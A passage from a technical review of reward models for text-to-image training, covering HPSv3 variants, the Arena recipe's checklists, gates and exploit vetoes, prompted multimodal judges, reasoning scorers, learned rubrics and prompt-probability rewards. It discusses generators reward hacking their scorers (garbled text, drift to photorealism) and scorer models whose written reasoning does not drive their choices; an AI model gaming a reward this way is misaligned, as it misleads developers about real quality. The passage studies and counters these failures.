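| Generator | Reward model | GenEval: start | GenEval: best | GenEval: step 500 | CLIP: start | CLIP: step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.281 | 0.276 |
| | HPSv3++ | 94.7 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 0.281 | 0.261 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 87.0 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 0.271 | 0.263 |
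| | HPSv3++ | 87.0 | 90.8 | 90.3 | 0.271 | 0.246 |

On FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3++ prevented the late fall in GenEval accuracy, but the CLIP score dropped more than it did with HPSv3. On SDXL, GenEval accuracy ended below its starting point with both reward models. The researchers acknowledge that both become more prone to reward hacking under aggressive settings.

The experiments compare two complete scorers, so they can't show how much the stage number contributed. HPSv3++ also learned from more than 190,000 human-labelled pairs of Qwen-Image pictures, which may matter more in a test on Qwen-Image.

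### Checklists, gates and vetoes

The Arena recipe combines the preference score with rewards for separate, checkable requirements. Before training, Gemini models wrote questions for each of 10,000 prompts. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answered the prompt's questions about each image.

The first checklist covers what should be in the image and has an average of 18 questions per prompt. For a logo prompt, one question is whether the name is clearly visible. Questions can depend on one another. If the image has no skulls, for example, the answer to "Are the skulls tiny?" counts as "no". The reward is the share of "yes" answers.

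The second checklist covers what shouldn't be in the image, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. It would work badly for an open prompt like "cat in red moccasins", where the user leaves the rest to the generator, so a gate applies it only to prompts that call for strict adherence (31% of the total). The gate's classifier agreed with human labels on 89.5% of 400 prompts. With the Arena reward, the gate raised the win rate against the original FLUX.2-dev from 60.5% to 64.2%.

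Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of this version and found two recurring exploits: unrequested garbled text and the drift towards photorealism. They wrote a detector question for each. The text question applies to every image. The realism question compares the new image with one by the original generator, and is used only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

A detected exploit triggers a veto. If $z$ is the normalized preference reward, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

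$$\bar z = z - v\max(z, 0).$$

| Preference reward | Exploit detected | Reward after the veto |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | no | 1.5 − 0 = +1.5 |
| +1.5 | yes | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| −0.4 | yes | −0.4 − 0 = −0.4 |

The program adds the checklist rewards after applying the veto, so an attractive picture with garbled text loses its reward for attractiveness but keeps any reward for following the prompt. An unattractive picture gains nothing by avoiding garbled text. A bonus for passing the detectors would instead let the generator make up for a dull picture. With the Arena reward, the bonus led to a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

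But the vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, which had been 64.2% without them. With vetoes, the generator won more comparisons for clean text and prompt-following but fewer for composition and style. Averaging the weights of the two trained versions gave a win rate of 66.0%. The confidence intervals of all three results overlap, and Ban and colleagues trained each version only once. Most of the improvement over the preference score alone therefore came from the checklists and the gate. On 791 prompts from another source, the averaged version won 60.1% of comparisons and the version without vetoes won 56.3%.

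### The verdict of human voters

Blind votes by users of the Arena site provide a test that doesn't depend on an AI judge. The site converts them into ratings:

| Generator | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

On the usual rating scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, and a 20-point lead about 53%. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, the gains are 69 ± 19 for FLUX.2-dev and 20 ± 14 for Ideogram-4. The FLUX.2-dev gain is large and clear, but the Ideogram-4 gain is small and might be close to zero.

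FLUX.2-dev had already reached 1190.3 with the checklists and the gate. Vetoes and weight averaging added 12 points, which is within the margin of error. Ban and colleagues used no vetoes for Ideogram-4 because they saw no clear exploits after its first round of training.

The reward model was trained on votes from the same site, and the training prompts also came from the site's users. The ratings show that the method works for that audience, but not how well it would work for people with other tastes or prompts.

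### What each remedy needs in advance

| Remedy | What developers need beforehand |
|---|---|
| KL penalty or better clipping | no knowledge of the exploit |
| Several rewards | at least one reward that responds to the exploit |
| Prompt checklists | the requirements of each prompt |
| Stage number in the scorer | images from earlier training runs |
| ArtifactReward | examples of the kind of defect |
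| Ba and colleagues' collapse detector | images from earlier failures of each reward |
| Vetoes | a description of the exploit |

The last three work best against failures that someone has already seen. The Arena detectors didn't exist until a first training run produced the exploits, and a new reward model or generator may lead to different ones. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that rewards for rendering text can lead to gigantic lettering. A check for garbled text would miss this if the spelling were correct.

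Finding an unknown exploit still requires people to look at images. A developer can save the generator at regular intervals and have people compare each version with the original on the same 200 prompts. A second scorer can run more often, as PickScore did in the study where images drifted toward anime, but it may make the same errors as the first. Comparing several images for one prompt also reveals a loss of variety that pairwise votes can miss.

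## Is fine-tuning on labels better than the alternatives?

A team that needs scores for images has several alternatives to fine-tuning a model on human judgements. It can ask a strong general model which of two images is better, use reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons before it scores, check images against written rules, or measure how easily an untuned model can recover the prompt from the image. These methods differ in how many labels they need, how much computation each image takes, and how well they work on images unlike any that people have rated.

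### Asking a general model

The simplest method is to give a multimodal LLM a prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and ask which image is better. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, tested this on 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. To find pairs that were hard for models but clear to people, they had nine multimodal LLMs judge every candidate pair twice, once in each order, and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the images in each remaining pair. After the researchers dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear preference, the annotators' agreement was 95.3%.

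| Model | Fine-tuned on human preferences between images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | yes | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | yes | 54.7% |
| PickScore | yes | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | yes | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | yes | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked to choose | no | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probability of "yes" | no | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to choose | no | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, asked to choose | no | 64.1% |
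| GPT-5, asked to choose | no | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, asked to choose | no | 74.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro beat HPSv3 by 14 points without any training on image preferences. It came out in November 2025, so newer general models may do better. GPT-5 also beat HPSv3, and the filter is unlikely to explain its lead. GPT-5 was one of the nine models used to filter the pairs, and this removed many pairs it would have got right. But fine-tuned scorers can come close. UnifiedReward-Flex, which writes out its criteria before choosing, scored 69.2% on this benchmark in its developers' own test.

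Most of the accuracy gain that Hu and colleagues attribute to preference training is available without any training. UnifiedReward, the preference-trained model, beat its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 9.4 points. But reading the base model's probability of "yes", instead of asking it to choose, raises its accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%. The remaining 1.5 points are about one standard error for a test of this size.

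Fine-tuning made a much larger difference on older images. In Su and colleagues' test on ImageReward's pairs, HPSv3 beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B's probability of "Yes" by 10 points, compared with 2 points here. HPSv3's fine-tuning apparently helps much less with the newer generators.

The ranking also reverses on images like those in the scorers' training data. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports that Qwen3-VL-32B picked the preferred image in only 63.8% of pairs from PickScore's data and 62.6% from HPSv3's, and that prompted models were up to 10 points worse than fine-tuned scorers on these pairs. The labels reflect the habits of particular groups of people, which a scorer can learn from examples that a general model doesn't have. Single users' choices are also noisier than the verdicts in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, but noise lowers the accuracy of both kinds of model.

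General models are less accurate at comparing two images when both come from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 79.7% on images from different generators and 70.4% on images from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. The same-generator figures matter most for picking the best of several images or training a generator. Even so, selecting images with a prompted model can help. When GPT-5 chose the best of eight FLUX images in a knockout tournament, the generator's score on a prompt-following test rose from 73% to 79%.

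A tournament among eight images takes seven comparisons, or 14 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Training a generator takes far more comparisons. The Arena training run scored 172,800 images in groups of 24, and comparing one reference image in each group with the other 23, in both orders, would have taken about 331,000 comparisons. Taking a majority vote over nine answers to the same question raised accuracy by about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for Qwen3-VL.

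### Training a model to reason first

Reinforcement learning needs human judgements too, so it replaces supervised fine-tuning but not the labels. Q-Insight, a scorer built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learns to write a short assessment of an image before giving a score. VisualQuality-R1 does the same, but its training rewards correct rankings of images instead of scores close to the ratings. The basic method, which Jia, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-IQA*, describe and extend, works like this:

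1. The model looks at a rated image and writes several answers, each with some reasoning followed by a score.
2. An answer earns 1 point if its score is within 0.5 of the mean opinion score, and 0 otherwise.
3. As in Flow-GRPO, training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, including their reasoning, and the others less likely.

Suppose people rated an image 3.4, and the model's four answers end with the scores 3.2, 3.6, 4.1 and 2.5. The first two are close enough to 3.4 to earn 1 point each and the others earn 0, so training favours the first two. Nobody has to write an example explanation, because training selects from the explanations the model produces itself.

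### Does supervised fine-tuning memorize?

Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning on ImageReward's test in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025). With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the starting model, supervised training on HPSv2's pairs gave an accuracy of 66.9% and reinforcement learning gave 67.2%, a difference of half a standard error. A model that had merely memorized HPSv2's pairs could not have done so well on another project's images. These results don't support the claim, often made by supporters of reinforcement learning, that supervised fine-tuning makes a model memorize its training data. The paper itself makes this claim, citing an earlier study of other tasks.

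They report a clear advantage for reinforcement learning on images from newer generators, but a model can do worse on new images without having memorized old ones.

One of their experiments also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't prevent overfitting, and that in this case the kind of label mattered more than the training method. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict ImageReward's absolute ratings instead of choices between images. The model learned a scale on which almost any modern image is excellent, so it gave the highest score to most images from newer generators, and its choices among them were close to random.

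Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Reasoning as Representation*, training Qwen2.5-VL on KonIQ's photographs in three ways. The last row shows DeQA-Score, which also had supervised training on KonIQ but uses a different base model. The figures are SRCCs.

| Training | KonIQ | LIVE Challenge | AGIQA-3K | CSIQ | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.866 | 0.728 | 0.739 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
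| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 0.901 | 0.852 | 0.728 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning (Q-Insight) | 0.916 | 0.865 | 0.764 | 0.824 | 0.783 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.941 | 0.879 | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.765 |

The supervised version did worst on average and also on KonIQ, its training set. If it had memorized that set, it would probably have done well on similar photographs and badly elsewhere. It scored far below Q-Align and DeQA-Score on KonIQ, so its training recipe was probably weak. DeQA-Score's better recipe closes most of the gap to Q-Insight. More than half of the gain from reasoning comes from a single test set, CSIQ.

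With more training data, supervised scorers moved ahead. Zhao and colleagues compared five scorers trained on KonIQ, SPAQ, KADID-10k and PIPAL together:

| Scorer | Training | Four familiar sets | Four unseen sets | AGIQA-3K (one of the unseen sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Align | supervised | 0.869 | 0.788 | 0.722 |
| DeQA-Score | supervised | 0.882 | 0.799 | 0.735 |
| Q-Insight | reinforcement learning | 0.776 | 0.740 | 0.757 |
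| VisualQuality-R1 | reinforcement learning | 0.826 | 0.781 | 0.753 |
| RACT | reinforcement learning, then supervised | 0.842 | 0.816 | 0.763 |

Q-Insight is rewarded for matching rating values, so the differences between the datasets' scales hurt its performance. DeQA-Score beat both scorers trained purely by reinforcement learning, on familiar images and, on average, on unseen ones. But the reasoning scorers were about 0.02 ahead on generated images, which may be because their base model is newer.

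RACT, the researchers' own method, did best on unseen images. It first trains a separate model on each dataset by reinforcement learning and uses these models to write assessments of the images. It then fine-tunes one of them on all the images and texts, using numerical scores from only one dataset. Adding the other datasets' scores didn't help on unseen images, probably because written descriptions of blur and noise carry over between datasets better than the raters' scales do.

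Whether a model memorizes or generalizes depends at least as much on the labels, the loss and the base model as on the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These results don't show that supervised fine-tuning inherently memorizes or that reinforcement learning inherently generalizes.

### What the written reasoning contributes

When Q-Insight produces its score, 95% of its attention goes to the assessment it has just written and 5% to the image. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model compresses about 1,000 visual tokens into fewer than 100 text tokens (words or word fragments), and that this short text is what carries over to new images. The attention figures alone can't prove this, because the model computed the text tokens' internal vectors using the image, and those vectors can contain visual information that the words don't express.

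Jia and colleagues found that during ordinary reinforcement learning, the written reasoning quickly shrank while the scores kept improving. They call this "think collapse", and it is a reason to doubt that the reasoning matters much. The reward depends on the final score, so longer reasoning earns nothing extra if a shorter text leads to the same score.

To prevent the collapse, they added a reward for useful reasoning. The program measures the probability the model assigns to each digit of the true rating, once after reasoning and once without it. It then adds the probabilities, giving the first digit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.1. Suppose the true rating is 3.4. After reasoning, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.7 and "4" a probability of 0.3, so the weighted sum is 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.73. Without reasoning, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, and the sum is 0.52. The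 bonus is the difference, 0.21, but the answer receives it only if its score is close enough to the true rating.

The bonus kept the reasoning long and raised accuracy on questions about image quality from 78.5% to 80.8%. It barely affected scoring. The finished model's average SRCC over six test sets was 0.82 whether or not it wrote reasoning before scoring. A retrained Q-Insight ranked images slightly better without reasoning on all six sets. Its SRCCs were much lower than those of the version in *Reasoning as Representation*, such as 0.573 instead of 0.736 on KADID-10k. The two versions were trained on different data, and the retrained one was trained only on scoring, so its results may not apply to the original.

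Gambashidze and colleagues ran a similar check on image preferences. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking" and tested the model on 5,139 choices between images from newer generators. Accuracy was 73% with the fixed sentence and 72% with the model's own reasoning, so the model had evidently learned to choose an image without relying on that reasoning.

Their remedy adds a listener, which is a frozen copy of the base model. The listener sees the images, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the final choice, and estimates the probability $p$ that the correct image is better. The reward is

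$$r = r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\max(0,\,p-0.5),$$

where the first two terms are 1 for a properly formatted answer and a correct choice, and 0 otherwise.

| Final choice | Listener's probability for the correct image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| correct | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| wrong | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| wrong | 0.3 | 1.00 |

A correct choice earns a higher reward if its explanation convinces another model, the listener. With the listener, accuracy on the newer images rose to 76%. Replacing the reasoning lowered it to 70%, so this model's answers did depend on its reasoning. The share of answers that contradicted their own reasoning fell only from 10.1% to 8.3%. On ImageReward's pairs, the listener made almost no difference to accuracy (67.4% with it and 67.2% without).

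Reasoning can also help train a scorer that doesn't reason. Zhao and colleagues had Q-Insight write assessments of its training images, then trained CLIP's image encoder to match each image with its text. The new scorer, RALI, stores 250 reference vectors, each with a score. It scores a new image by averaging these scores, giving more weight to the vectors most similar to the image. After training on KonIQ, RALI's average SRCC was 0.779, compared with Q-Insight's 0.783, and it took 3.4% as long per image. But on AGIQA-3K's generated images, its SRCC was 0.715, well below Q-Insight's 0.764 and slightly below DeQA-Score's.

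### Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

Developers can also combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. *NightIQA* (Tian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer multiple-choice questions about night photographs, such as which defect is most serious and where it appears. Supervised training used 6,769 pictures with artificial defects. Reinforcement learning then used 953 real photographs with detailed annotations, and rewarded the model for correct answers and for reasoning that resembled the annotations.

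| Training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.2% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 80.7% |

After one pass of reinforcement learning, the model with supervised training scored 78.6%, compared with 71.1% for the model without it, so supervised training gave the model a better start. The comparison doesn't include supervised training alone, so it can't show whether supervised training or reinforcement learning is better. The supervised stage also added thousands of pictures, and the researchers used the test results to choose the number of passes. The questions test knowledge of defects and don't measure how well a score matches people's ratings.

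Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1 answered 59.7% and 61.3% of these questions correctly, both lower than the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B's score. They are built on an older base model, but their training to reason about quality didn't prepare them for night photographs.

### Rules with learned weights

VisionReward (2024) established rubric scoring for images, with a learned weight for each yes-or-no answer. Gambashidze and colleagues say its reliance on detailed annotations of separate qualities made labelling more complicated.

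*AutoRubric-T2I* instead learns its rules from 256 ordinary preference pairs, without changing the model that answers the questions:

1. A multimodal LLM looks at each pair, explains why people might have preferred one image, and turns the explanation into general rules.
2. Another model checks every image against every rule. Its probability of "yes" is the image's score on that rule.
3. A regression gives each rule a weight, and the program keeps a limited number of the most useful rules.
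4. The program finds pairs that the weighted rules still rank wrongly, asks for new rules that would explain them, and returns to step 2.

The program ignores pairs that it has already selected more than four times, since their labels may simply be wrong.

Let $d_{ij}$ be the preferred image's score on rule $j$ minus the other image's, for pair $i$. The regression chooses the weights $w_j$ that minimize

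$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \ln \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j d_{ij}\Big).$$

The first part penalizes every nonzero weight, so a rule that contributes too little to the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. The second part is the Bradley–Terry loss. Fine-tuning would adjust millions or billions of weights, but this regression has only one per rule, so a few hundred pairs can be enough.

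Here is how a finished rubric might score the two ice cream pictures:

| Rule | Weight | Flooded city | Glossy cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image shows everything the prompt describes | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Buildings and objects have a plausible shape | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The colours are vivid | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 2.16 | 1.48 |

The flooded city wins by 0.68 points, which implies that 66% of people would prefer it. The table also shows why it wins, and that it lost points for its leaning buildings. A developer who cares more about architecture can change a weight or rewrite a rule without training anything. For the chef's hat picture, where a generator trained on HPSv3 had added a person, the separate scores were high for surface quality but low for the details of the prompt.

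However, a readable rule may not show why the model scored an image as it did. A model asked to check for "plausible shape" may still be responding to gloss. With only 256 pairs, useless rules can also look good by chance. A rule unrelated to people's preferences agrees with 50% of the labels on average, with a standard error of about 3 points. The best of 100 such rules would agree with about 58%. *AutoRubric-T2I* therefore checks its chosen rules on separate validation pairs.

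The method also needs more than 256 labelled examples, because it selects informative ones from a larger labelled collection. To select them, it uses an existing reward model to estimate how strongly people would prefer one image in each pair. A team starting with no labels would not have that collection and might not have a suitable reward model.

The learned rules outperformed fine-tuned scorers on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* and as a reward for training generators. But the fine-tuned multimodal scorers in the comparison started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the rules ran on Qwen3-VL or Gemini 3 Flash. Even without learned rules, Qwen3-VL-8B gets 59.4% on that benchmark, about the same as HPSv3. The paper's baselines don't include Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on the same 256 pairs, which would be needed to show what the rules themselves contribute.

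*AutoRubric-T2I* uses the same rules for every prompt, while the checklists in the Arena recipe vary by prompt. General rules can be learned once and reused, but they don't cover details specific to one prompt, such as whether a logo has the right name on it.

### Reading the prompt back from the image

A multimodal LLM learns in pre-training to predict the text that accompanies an image. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, use this ability as a reward without collecting any labels. Their method, SpectraReward, shows an untuned model the generated image and then the prompt, and records how probable the model found each word before it appeared. For an image $x$ and a prompt with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_T$, the reward is

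$$R(x,c) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \ln p\,(c_{t+1}\mid c_1,\dots,c_t,\,x).$$

Suppose the prompt mentions "two cats". If the image shows two cats, the model might give "two" a probability of 0.6 and "cats" 0.9, for an average logarithm of −0.31. If it shows five cats, the probability of "two" might fall to 0.1, which lowers the average to −1.20. In the researchers' examples, the drop was concentrated on the word that didn't match the image. Replacing a guitar with a chair, for instance, made "guitar" much less probable and changed the probabilities of the other words less.

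Some words are easy to predict without any image, so the scores are comparable only among images for the same prompt, as with reward models trained on preference pairs. The reward in this form is therefore unsuitable for filtering a collection of images with different prompts.

The readout made a large difference when Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL, a model that both reads and generates images, with rewards from its own image-reading part. BAGEL's accuracy on GenEval was 84.0% before training. It fell to 77.7% when the reward was a written rating from 1 to 5 and to 83.1% when the reward was the probability of "yes", but rose to 89.5% when the reward was the probability of the prompt.

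Comparisons with fine-tuned scorers are less clear, because the training algorithm also changed:

| Reward | Training algorithm | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | AlphaGRPO | 83.4% |
| UnifiedReward | AlphaGRPO | 83.7% |
| DVReward (questions about the prompt) | AlphaGRPO | 85.0% |
| DVReward | AWM | 88.0% |
| BAGEL's probability of the prompt | Flow-GRPO | 85.3% |
| BAGEL's probability of the prompt | AWM | 89.5% |

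Switching from AlphaGRPO to AWM added 3 points for DVReward, which also needs no preference labels. So about half of the 6.1-point gap between HPSv3 and the best result could come from the algorithm, but no run combined HPSv3 with AWM. GenEval also tests only how well an image matches its prompt, which is one of several things HPSv3 learned to judge.

A larger reward model didn't always help. BAGEL reached 87.8% when the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL supplied the reward, 88.3% with the 30-billion version and 86.8% with the 235-billion version. It scored higher than with any of the three when its own image-reading part supplied the reward. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model judges a generator's images more usefully if the two were trained together, and that larger models' extra capacity goes to skills other than describing pictures. In line with this, Gemma 3 without instruction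 training gave a better reward than the usual version on two of three measures and did equally well on the third.

These differences are small, and which model is larger depends on whether one counts all parameters or only those used for each token. The 30-billion version uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, and the 235-billion version about 22 billion. Measured by parameters used per token, the results get steadily worse with size. Although larger models usually do better, the 235-billion version of Qwen3-VL also did worse than the 32-billion version in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, choosing the preferred image in 62.0% of pairs compared with 64.1%.

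SpectraReward also improved other generators. Z-Image's GenEval accuracy rose from 81.9% to 91.0%, and Qwen-Image's from 87.9% to 90.5%. But the benchmarks mainly test whether images show what the prompt calls for. If the prompt doesn't mention hands, a sixth finger may hardly change the probability of the prompt's words. A generator that supplies its own reward may also fail to penalize the mistakes it tends to make.

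### When each choice is reasonable

| Method | Human labels for training | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned scorer | thousands of ratings to millions of choices | one pass per image |
| Prompted general model | none | one or two calls per comparison |
| Reasoning scorer | the same kinds of labels as fine-tuning | often dozens of written tokens per image |
| Learned rules | 256 pairs selected from a larger set | one answer per rule and image |
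| Probability of the prompt | none | one pass per image |

Supervised fine-tuning suits a team that has many labels and expects to score a large number of images like the labelled ones. It also suits a team that wants to predict the taste of a particular group, such as a service's own users, because a general model has no information about that taste. Either team has to keep collecting labels as image generators change.

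A strong general model is probably a better judge than a fine-tuned scorer for comparing a few generators on a thousand prompts, especially if the available scorers were trained on older images. The cost per comparison matters little at that scale. A team that wants to repeat the measurement later should save the images and a set of human verdicts, because a commercial model can change or disappear.

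**Reinforcement learning with reasoning** is worth trying when the scorer is trained on ratings from one collection but has to work on others, or when users want an explanation with the score. The team should compare the results with a good supervised recipe, such as DeQA-Score's, and also test the model with its reasoning switched off. If the scores are just as good without reasoning, the team can leave it off and save most of the computation.

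**Learned rules** suit a team that has a few hundred labelled pairs and needs to see or change the criteria. They are less suitable for qualities that people recognize but can't easily put into words.

The **probability of the prompt** is a good reward when the generator's main problem is leaving out objects or getting their number or position wrong. It needs a second reward for appearance, which a fine-tuned preference scorer can supply.
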